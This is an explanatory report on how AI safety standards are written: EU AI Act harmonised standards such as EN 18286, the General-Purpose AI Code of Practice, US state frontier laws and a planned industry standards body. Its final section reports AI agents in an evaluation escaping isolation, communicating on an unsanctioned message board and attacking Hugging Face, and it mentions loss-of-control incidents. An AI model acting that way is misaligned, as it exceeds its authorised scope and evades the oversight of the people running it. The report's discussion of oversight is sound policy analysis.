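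A gatekeeper of this kind needs staff who can read a technical text closely and a law specific enough to check it against. The Commission had both for passwords. The citation came five and a half months after the first part was published, which left companies about six months before the requirements applied on 1 August 2025. The Commission can also flag an omission, as it does for many older radio standards that do not address receiver performance.

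The Commission cannot write the missing text itself, so when it found that none of the methods listed for the update criteria in the third part was sufficient, it could not supply a better one. Any manufacturer whose payment device falls under that clause must therefore have it assessed by an independent body, however good the design. The restriction was still in force in December 2025.

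## What has the committee writing standards for the EU AI Act produced?

By December 2026 JTC 21 had finished one standard that companies can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management for AI. The European Commission cited it in the Official Journal in October 2026, about 41 months after first asking for standards. The standards on risk management, data, bias and cybersecurity are still drafts. All of these standards concern "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software or AI that helps to run a power grid. The general-purpose models behind chatbots come under a separate Code of Practice. Most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them by 16 months, partly because the standards were late.

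### From the first request to the first citation

CEN and CENELEC set up the committee in June 2021, when the Act was only a proposal. In May 2023 the Commission asked them to deliver standards by April 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat to national officials. The Act did not appear in the Official Journal until July 2024, so the drafters spent more than a year interpreting a law that could still change and then had nine months before the deadline to work from the final wording.

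The committee missed its deadline. In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request for standards with one that matched the final Act. The new deadline was August 2026, the month in which the high-risk requirements were due to start. Even if the committee had met this deadline, the Commission would have had no time to assess the standards and companies would have had no time to follow them.

The quality management standard moved ahead of the others. Its working group unanimously agreed on the draft on 14 October 2025, according to ETUC, and the public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC approved the text in June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and had published it by the end of July. The Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which cites the standard, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database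 of digital regulation. The Commission announced it five days later, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on the Spanish engineers' website Ingenieros.es.

### Why the Commission refused ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC had already published a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It came from SC 42, the international AI committee that a Huawei executive chaired. Companies had good reason to want the EU to accept it, because an outside auditor can certify that a firm follows the standard, and a single certificate could have worked in Europe and everywhere else. Amazon's cloud business announced its certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025.

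The European Commission concluded that the standard could not satisfy Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited "foundational differences in the understanding of the concept of 'risk'" and a different overall objective.

ISO/IEC 42001 uses the general ISO definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. An organisation starts from its own goals and asks what might help or hinder them. Standards.ie's catalogue entry, *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), describes the standard's purpose as helping an organisation to use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives". The Act, by contrast, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

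Suppose hiring software rejects qualified applicants over 50 more often than younger ones. A vendor assessing the risk to its own business will consider how likely a lawsuit is, what it would cost and whether customers would leave. That risk is small if few applicants learn why they were rejected. But under the Act's definition of risk, the unfair rejections are themselves the harm, whether or not anyone complains.

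ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems may affect individuals and society. But the organisation chooses which of the listed controls to apply, as long as it justifies leaving out the others. This flexibility is reasonable in a voluntary standard for any kind of organisation, but too loose for a law that sets minimum duties.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the international text anyway, as EN ISO/IEC 42001, in March 2026. It is a European standard but not the harmonised standard for Article 17, because it does not cover all of the Act's quality management requirements, according to ETUC. Because the two labels look alike, a buyer could mistake a certificate for EN ISO/IEC 42001 for proof of compliance with the harmonised standard.

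### What EN 18286 requires

iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, includes the opening clauses of the October 2025 enquiry draft. The draft follows Article 17 of the Act much more closely than it follows ISO/IEC 42001. The published standard may differ from the draft in places.

| | Article 17 of the Act | EN 18286 (enquiry draft) | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
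| Purpose | Ensure compliance with the Act | "Quality" means meeting the regulatory requirements | Responsible AI in pursuit of the organisation's objectives |
| Compliance strategy | A written strategy, including how the provider manages changes to the system | A documented strategy covering each essential requirement, data, monitoring after sale and incidents | The organisation works out which legal and other requirements are relevant to it |
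| Serious incidents | Procedures for reporting them to the authorities | A separate clause on reporting them | A plan for informing users, which the organisation can leave out if it gives reasons |

As the incident row shows, a company could follow ISO/IEC 42001 faithfully and report a dangerous failure to its customers but not to a regulator.

EN 18286 covers how a company works, much like the safety management system in the driverless-vehicle regulation. It does not set required levels of accuracy or acceptable levels of bias for AI systems. For each essential requirement of the Act, the draft standard lets the provider choose among cited harmonised standards, official specifications, other standards and its own technical solutions. In one of its examples, a company that sells AI fall detectors relies on a method it developed itself after a detailed risk assessment.

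The choice will matter more once other harmonised standards exist. The draft also takes seven of its definitions, including those of central concepts such as "risk", "harm" and "severity", from the risk management standard, which was still a working draft when JTC 21 finished the management standard.

The 2026 amendments to the Act let all small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, use a simplified quality management system, an option previously limited to the very smallest companies. The full requirements will therefore fall mainly on larger providers.

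### The Commission's review of the drafts

In February 2025, Commission officials from the department responsible for digital policy and the Joint Research Centre reviewed every draft harmonised standard for the Act. They complained mainly about the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and the standards' structure and scope. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman does not specify whether the requirements were too vague or too detailed. They were more likely too vague, because the officials' checklist requires text clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests that others can reproduce.

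EN 18286 fits badly with another criterion on the checklist, that requirements should concern a product's design and properties and not a company's competence or resources. A quality management standard is largely about the company, and the enquiry draft has clauses headed "Resources" and "Competence". The Commission must have relaxed the criterion here, since Article 17 regulates how the company is run.

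The Commission can hire outside consultants to assess standards for other laws, but it decided to rely on its own technical staff for the AI Act. According to the Parliament, the Commission had too few technical staff in the emissions working group.

In autumn 2025 officials found that the cybersecurity draft could not yet support a presumption of conformity, so its drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. In November the Commission told the committee that it would move its checks earlier and assess every requested standard before the public enquiry, when defects are much easier to correct than after a vote.

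### The accelerated procedure

In October 2025 the Technical Boards gave six late drafts to a small group of experts and let a standard skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. Normally the committee must address the enquiry comments before that vote.

According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, if the formal vote is skipped, the committee deals with the enquiry comments in the next version, which it starts work on straight after publication. A loophole that a consumer group found during the enquiry could therefore appear in the published standard, and companies could rely on it until the revision, unless the Commission refused to cite the clause, as it did with the password option in EN 18031.

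The committee may have softened this. The calendar it presented in Copenhagen in November 2025 included short, fixed periods for resolving comments and a stage called "final validation", so the committee apparently planned to deal with at least some comments before publication.

Several project leaders, the experts in charge of individual standards, publicly asked CEN and CENELEC on 23 October to restore the consensus process. They argued that handing the drafts to handpicked experts broke the bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). CEN and CENELEC replied the same day that the measures were "exceptional" and intended to get the standards out on time, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025). They added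 that the working groups would still see each draft, that anyone could comment during the enquiry, and that CEN and CENELEC had consulted the four EU-funded organisations.

*Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that the standards bodies were relying on existing rules to shorten the procedure. Even if that is correct, the protesters had a good point about which drafts were fast-tracked, because these concern trustworthiness, datasets and bias. Davis and Schmidt's objection to leaving questions of value to engineers applies even more strongly to a small group of engineers. But the project leaders were defending their own control over the texts, and the ordinary process had already missed one deadline.

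EN 18286 seems to have gone through the normal process, so it provides little evidence about how the shortcut works. Its working group had agreed on the draft before the new rules could affect it, and iTeh Standards records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026.

### Where the other standards stand

The acceleration was meant to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. With less than a month left, the main ones were still drafts, as far as the public record shows.

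| Subject | Latest step on record |
|---|---|
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Drafters finished the text in December 2025; a German edition for comment followed in June 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | The committee planned an enquiry for January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | The committee planned an enquiry for February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | After the rewrite, a Slovenian edition for comment appeared in July 2026 |
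| Conformity assessment | The committee relaunched the editorial team in late 2025 and planned an enquiry by February 2026 |
| Datasets; bias | The committee expected working drafts around the end of 2025 |

The risk management draft went to the Commission with a revised scope before the enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) now lists the German edition as withdrawn, perhaps because a newer text is replacing it. The cybersecurity date comes from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026).

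After EN 18286 was published, Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, counted 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development. The published ones include technical reports, which contain information but no binding requirements, and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. Only one of the committee's texts has the legal effect the Commission asked for.

EN 18286 took exactly a year to go from an agreed draft to citation. If the risk management standard takes as long, counting from its German edition of June 2026, the Commission will cite it around June 2027. Companies would then have about six months to apply it before the new deadline for most high-risk systems. Skipping the formal vote might give them a couple more months, but a serious objection from the Commission could leave them no time before the deadline.

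### How the delay changed the law

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk requirements apply only once standards and other support were available. The date these legal requirements took effect would then have depended partly on how quickly a committee in two private organisations worked.

The Parliament and the Council settled on dates instead. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. They apply to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2028, a year later than planned. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI still applies from its original date of August 2026.

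In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lawmakers justified the amendment by saying that the "delayed preparation of standards" and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment systems had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The committee was therefore only part of the cause. The amendment was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original requirements would have started to apply.

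The same regulation gives the standards bodies more work. Many manufacturers must comply with both the AI Act and a product law, and the recitals ask the Commission to request further standards that cover both "without undue delay". Those standards are supposed to build on AI standards that are still unfinished.

### Why were the standards late?

An unrealistic timetable explains much of the delay. The Commission's first request allowed 23 months, but a European standard takes six years on average. EN 18286 took a little over three years from request to publication, which was longer than the Commission allowed but faster than average.

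The subject was also hard to standardize. Electrical engineers could build on decades of research into what current does to the body, but no comparable method exists for measuring interference with a fundamental right. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that adding fundamental rights to a product safety law posed a new kind of challenge for standards. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a blog on AI standards, observed that the regulator was asking for standards in areas with no state of the art. He also compared the delay with others, including the revision of a European cement standard that had gone on for more than a decade.

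Consensus took time because so many people had to agree. Around 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting. The risk management group alone had to work through more than 400 "reconsideration requests", in which members apparently ask the group to revisit points it has already dealt with. Some such disagreement is useful, since the candle-flame rule failed only because outsiders forced national committees to reconsider.

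Many experts took part, but the secretariat told governments that a large number of them were new to writing standards. The Commission blamed the delays mostly on a shortage of technical expertise. In late 2025 the dataset project was still asking for more contributions. On 30 September 2025 the Technical Board paused registration of new projects not directly linked to the Commission's request until the enquiry on the requested standards was over, which suggests that side projects had been taking up experts' time.

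Obstruction by companies is harder to assess. The Parliament's inquiry could accuse industry representatives in the emissions working group of reopening settled topics because it obtained papers and heard witnesses. JTC 21's minutes are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell who filed the 400 requests or whether they improved the text. The order in which the standards are arriving is also inconclusive. Quality management had close international models and finished first, while risk management and bias, which have fewer, are behind. The difficulty of the subjects could explain this order, but so could a campaign against the requirements likely to cost companies most.

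While the law had a fixed starting date, late standards hurt companies that wanted a presumption of conformity. Once the Commission proposed tying that date to the standards, companies could gain from delay because it might postpone the law. But the proposal came seven months after the committee had missed its first deadline, so it cannot explain the original delay. The timetable, the subject and the shortage of drafters seem enough to explain most of it. Some companies may have added to the delay, but nothing on the public record shows that they did.

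### Signs of capture in the standards so far

JTC 21's working papers are confidential, so the origins of its text can't be properly traced, but the source notes in the EN 18286 draft give partial evidence. Of the draft's 30 management terms, 16 come from the common template that ISO and IEC use for management standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. For "quality", the drafters took the ISO definition and added the word "regulatory", so that satisfying customers no longer counts. "Risk" and "harm" follow the Act's approach. The committee appears to have drafted competently, borrowing ordinary vocabulary from the international standards and replacing the terms on which legal protection depends. The consumer organisation ANEC had experts working on the text from the beginning.

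EN 18286 cannot yet be checked against an outside benchmark comparable to road emissions, because nobody has figures on how often high-risk AI systems harm people and the requirements have not begun to apply. For now, it can only be checked against the wording of Article 17. The Commission accepted that the standard meets that article when it cited it, but a company can have every procedure in Article 17 and still sell a hiring tool that discriminates.

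The results are mixed for industry. Companies that already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate did not get the easier route, because Commission officials read the text closely and refused it. But regulated companies gained 16 months without the main requirements, which is worth more to them than most clauses in a standard, whoever caused the delay.

The drafters of the risk management standard set aside contributions for a catalogue of AI risks, and their working group planned to return to the subject in 2026. ETUC says they did this to finish the standard sooner, which is plausible, but the omission also suits the companies. Portail Qualité lists a checklist for AI risk management among the committee's projects, but as a technical report. If that is the same project, the catalogue will have no legal force. Members of the UN AI group had a shared catalogue to argue about. Under the European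 standard, each provider may have more freedom to decide which risks to examine, and an authority that thinks a risk is missing will have no agreed list to cite.

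## Who writes safety requirements for frontier AI now?

A panel of independent experts wrote the EU's detailed requirements for the models behind chatbots. Developers commented and lobbied, and they could choose not to sign. In California, New York and Illinois, each developer writes its own safety rules and the state holds the company to them. Neither the EU nor any American state yet relies on a standards committee to regulate these models, and JTC 21's standards do not cover them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to found a standards body, which would be the closest equivalent in frontier AI to the industry-led groups that write electrical standards.

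### How independent experts drafted the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are broad, and the Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets them out in more detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few that build the most advanced ones, according to the European Commission.

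The Commission appointed 13 experts in September 2024 to draft the Code, and some 1,000 participants could comment in plenary sessions and workshops (Euronews, 2025). Nine of the 13 wrote the Safety and Security chapter. The title page of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists the nine, who include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. In a statement on a website maintained by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety charity, they call themselves "independent AI experts with experience in industry, academia, and policymaking".

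These chairs and vice-chairs read the comments, decided what to change and issued a new draft without needing a vote or consensus, so no participant could hold up a clause the way a single government can at WP.29.

Model developers had their own channel for commenting on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The chairs' introduction to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the ways to comment as an EU survey, "provider workshops" and working group meetings. The AI Act gives some basis for this. It lets the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, invite developers to take part in drawing up a code, while campaign groups, academics and other companies may only support the process.

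### External evaluation, draft by draft

One of the most disputed requirements was testing by people outside the company. The first draft, in November 2024, committed developers to independent expert assessment throughout a model's life but left much of the detail open.

Developers objected. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, complained in February 2025 that the drafters were asking for third-party testing that the Act did not require. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the whole second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobby paper.

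The third draft, in March 2025, was more definite and would have required developers to obtain an independent assessment before release unless the model counted as sufficiently safe. The final rule, in an appendix to the Safety and Security chapter, requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model in addition to the company's own tests, with two exemptions. The company can skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the company must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model.

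A company may release a model after only internal testing if outsiders have already tested its predecessor and the new model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks. This exemption is sensible because qualified evaluators are scarce and would otherwise spend their time on near-duplicates. But if the benchmarks miss a dangerous new ability, the exemption will cover a model that especially needs outside testing.

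The developers therefore got exemptions that save them money and time, but the requirement remained and ended up much firmer than it began. Nobody outside the process can trace the exemptions to a particular company because the developers' submissions are not public. Campaigners had to rely on interviews and lobby papers such as Meta's.

### Did developers weaken the Code?

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded that tech companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting of the EU AI Code of Practice and had more access to the drafters, and that this "weakened the rules around advanced AI". Euronews (2025) reported that in June the groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, alleging conflicts of interest among the consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU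 AI Code of Practice*, an article in Tech Policy Press, likewise accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process.

Some changes between drafts support the campaigners. Earlier drafts had key performance indicators, which officials could use to measure whether a company was keeping a commitment. The chairs dropped them in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and told stakeholders not to expect them back. They tightened the reporting duties instead, which gives officials more to read but fewer fixed measures to check it against.

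Large-scale discrimination also lost its place on the list of risks that every developer must assess. In the final chapter that list has four entries:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Developers must still consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The drafters may have had a good reason for the change, since most discrimination arises when someone uses a model for a particular purpose, such as hiring, and the Act regulates those uses separately.

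The third draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk and the final chapter has 10, but counting them is less helpful because the drafters merged several.

The Commission's account differs from the campaigners' mainly in tone. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, praised the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, thought developers had "obtained important concessions" but members of the Parliament had secured provisions on copyright and fundamental rights. The Commission, the campaigners and Benifei all accept that developers influenced the text. Nobody has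 shown how much less safe the concessions made it, because there is no outside measure of harm by which to compare the drafts.

### What a developer gains by signing

Because the Code is voluntary, developers had a kind of influence over it that carmakers do not have over a UN regulation. The Commission needed the big companies to sign, or its detailed text would have covered nobody. Benifei also linked the concessions to compliance, saying that developers now had no excuse not to uphold the Code.

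By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and none of the leading Chinese developers appeared on the list.

Refusing to sign the Code does not release a company from the AI Act. A signatory can use the Code to show that it meets its duties, whereas Meta, which refused, has to convince the AI Office by other means. Relying on the Code is weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, and the Act allows it only until such a standard exists. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties against new models since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Older models have until August 2027 to comply,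 as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains.

The Commission could go further and give the Code general validity across the EU through an implementing act. A member of the European Parliament suggested this in a complaint that led the Ombudsman to open another inquiry in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). The complaint alleged that the Code exempts developers in some circumstances from the Act's requirement to keep information on energy use up to date. The Commission had replied that it could assess whether the Code as a whole was adequate but could not amend particular provisions.

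If the Commission is right, it has less precise control over the Code than over harmonised standards. When a committee let manufacturers make passwords optional in EN 18031, officials withheld legal effect from that option and accepted the rest. With the Code, they would have to accept a weak clause or reject the whole text, and few officials would reject it after nine months of drafting.

### State laws that bind developers to their own promises

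California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risks from their models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect then, but its framework and audit duties begin in 2028, according to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. SB 315's main duties fall on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). California and New York use similar thresholds, so the laws affect perhaps half a dozen companies.

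The states list the subjects a framework must cover, and each developer decides what to promise on each. A Californian framework must address how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, according to A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law*. This requirement does not oblige the company to follow any particular standard.

A developer has more say under these laws than a company has in any of the committees described so far, because it can write its framework without anyone else's agreement. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to American securities law, which leaves investors to judge a business but punishes the company for misinforming them. The comparison is apt, but the people a dangerous model might harm are often not its customers and can't protect themselves by reading the framework.

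The arrangement also rewards vagueness. Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test every new model for four weeks, and another promises "appropriate" testing. If both test for two weeks, only the first has broken its promise. Concern for reputation may push companies to be more precise, since customers, journalists and researchers compare the frameworks, but company lawyers will see the risk in precise commitments.

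### What will an Illinois auditor check?

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York require companies only to describe how they use third parties, which lets each company decide how much outside checking to have, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out. The Illinois auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors need proven technical expertise. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

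An audit requires a method and criteria for judging the company. For the method, the law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase comes from financial auditing, where such standards cover how to plan the work, gather evidence and report doubts. They don't specify how much help with a biological weapon a model may give before it is too dangerous to release.

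Auditors will therefore mostly judge a developer against its own framework. NYU Stern's centre calls the audit "relatively modest" because it verifies compliance with the framework and does not evaluate the model's capabilities or whether the safeguards are good enough. If a framework sets a threshold for delaying a release, the auditor can check whether the company ran the test, recorded the score honestly and delayed the release when required. An auditor who thinks the threshold is reckless has no obvious place to report that. Crowell & Moring describe the audits more broadly, as an examination of model risks and mitigations, but an auditor who wanted to judge the mitigations would still need a standard to judge them by.

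In financial auditing, a private framework fills this gap. American auditors usually judge a company's internal controls against the framework from COSO, a committee sponsored by accounting and finance associations. AI auditors will probably look for something similar before 2028, and whoever writes it will strongly influence what it takes to pass an audit.

### Voluntary texts that a law could adopt

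Three sources already produce candidate safety requirements. One is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In 2025 it issued technical reports on developers' safety frameworks, covering how to set risk thresholds, assess capabilities, reduce risks and use third-party assessors. The Forum draws on its members' experts, so the companies that the state laws regulate are also advising on how to write the documents those laws require.

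The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, replaced the government's AI Safety Institute in June 2025. Government staff write its publications. So far these are mostly evaluations of particular models, such as a September 2025 report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and draft guidance, such as a January 2026 text on running automated benchmark tests. Some developers let the centre test their models, and developers can comment on the drafts but do not write them.

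Company employees do much of the drafting of ISO and IEC standards, and national bodies vote on them. The two organizations' AI committee, SC 42, published two relevant standards in 2025. ISO/IEC 42005 covers assessing an AI system's impact on people and society, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 is probably the closest thing to a professional standard for AI auditors, but it was written for audits against ISO/IEC 42001, which was not designed for catastrophic risks.

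*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' safety frameworks with international risk management standards and found that they agree on some points and differ on others. So few people do this work that some have more than one role in it. Marta Ziosi, for example, was also a vice-chair for the EU Code.

The American frontier laws refer to such texts only in general terms. California's names no particular standard, and Illinois's likewise requires developers to describe how they incorporate standards. Texas goes further in its general AI law, also in force since January 2026. It offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation and otherwise substantially follows a recognised framework, such as the generative-AI guidance of NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. The law gave NIST's voluntary guidance some legal force without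 any further vote on its contents.

### The plan for an industry standards body

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, an idea that came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind (AFP, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies hope to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, 2026). Its standards would cover pre-release testing, incident reports and the certification of independent auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

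The companies had first wanted federal oversight. A draft White House order would have created a public-private regulator, but it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

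The AI companies are modelling their new body on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA's members fund it and it writes their rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve those rules, and almost every broker that deals with the public has to belong. The AI companies' plan so far includes neither government approval of the rules nor compulsory membership. Without these, the new body would look more like the Frontier Model Forum with a testing programme. Its founders have not said what enforcement powers it would have.

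Membership is also unsettled. The working group does not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round of evaluations, according to 李, though the body would define which models count as frontier and could include them later. Some people in the industry fear that its standards will become a barrier to entry. Since *Allied Tube*, American companies that help write a private product standard have had reason to fear antitrust suits from the rivals it excludes.

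The group has also discussed who might run the body, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. The names discussed as possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The organisers had not yet approached everyone they had discussed. They were also still debating whether the body should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, which some members think lacks the resources to do it.

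Even a purely voluntary body could quickly acquire legal weight, because its standards would be obvious candidates for the industry best practice that a Californian framework must address and the best practices that an Illinois auditor must follow. If the body also certified the auditors, the regulated companies' auditors would get their certification from an organisation those companies had set up.

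### Proposals to give the pen to someone else

Other proposals would take the drafting away from developers, at least formally. The furthest advanced is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), an under secretary of commerce would make rules on the minimum content of developers' frameworks. The under secretary would also license independent verification organisations, which the very largest developers would have to hire, and penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026).

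A coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the Senate's leaders for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wants neither the companies nor the White House in charge. He argued for independent standard-setting and auditing on top of the companies' internal safety systems in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026).

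| Proposal | Who would write the requirements | Who would check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | A body founded by three developers | Auditors it certifies, and possibly the body itself |
| FRONTIER Act | A Commerce Department official sets minimum rules; developers write their frameworks | Federally licensed verification organisations |
| Coalition letter | The federal government | Independent auditors |
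| Gadinis | An independent standard-setter | Independent auditors |

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still write their own frameworks, but those frameworks would have to meet a federal minimum. The state laws set no such minimum. Much would depend on how specific the official made it. The Act might also override the state laws. An earlier draft by the same sponsors, released in June as part of a larger package, would have restricted state rules for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The coalition wants Congress to set a minimum and let states require more.

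Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission also asked in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Three members of the US House published an outline for another bipartisan safety bill on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

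Whoever writes the requirements will face the same shortage of usable methods. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticized OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation because its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods that "do not yet exist". A government official would have to ask someone to develop them, and many of the people able to do so now work for the developers or test models with the developers' permission.

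## Are industry-led working groups fit to write binding rules for frontier AI?

Frontier AI lacks most of the conditions under which industry-led groups have written sound safety rules. As of late 2026, there is no agreed measure of the worst harms, and new models come out far faster than committees write rules. Independent testers exist, and Europe has a gatekeeper, but both are weaker than their counterparts for cars or radio equipment.

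The earlier cases suggest six conditions. Because the cases come from only a few industries, the conditions are closer to a checklist than a tested theory.

| Condition | Where it mattered |
|---|---|
| An agreed way to measure the harm | Medical research on electric current let engineers set limits that laboratories can reproduce |
| Data that expose a weak rule | Road instruments showed diesels emitting two to four times the legal limit |
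| Knowledge outside the regulated firms | The Joint Research Centre reviewed the instruments, and the EU then cut the margin for error |
| Many firms with opposed interests | Electronics makers helped defeat a fire rule that would have enriched flame-retardant suppliers |
| A gatekeeper able to refuse the text | The European Commission withheld legal effect from an option to skip passwords |
| Time to revise | The EU cut the diesel factor from 2.1 to 1.10 in six years |

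### Measuring the harm and noticing a weak rule

Electrical engineers can say how much current through the body will injure someone, but testers of frontier AI measure what a model can do and must guess how much harm would follow. To assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers can score its answers to laboratory questions, but the score depends on the questions, the tools the model may use and how hard the testers try to get past its refusals. To estimate the danger from that score, they must also guess how many people would try to make a weapon and what else would stop them. Two careful laboratories could therefore rate the same model differently. Hacking is easier to test because a model either breaks into a practice network or doesn't, though the result may not carry over to real networks, which have defenders.

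Frontier AI does have incidents to learn from. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, the independent evaluator that investigated, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. A break-in like this can expose a weak containment rule, much as road tests exposed the diesels.

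AI companies hold most of the evidence about their models' safety. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies complained to Senate leaders that the companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. A public laboratory could test any diesel vehicle on sale without asking the manufacturer, but outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access.

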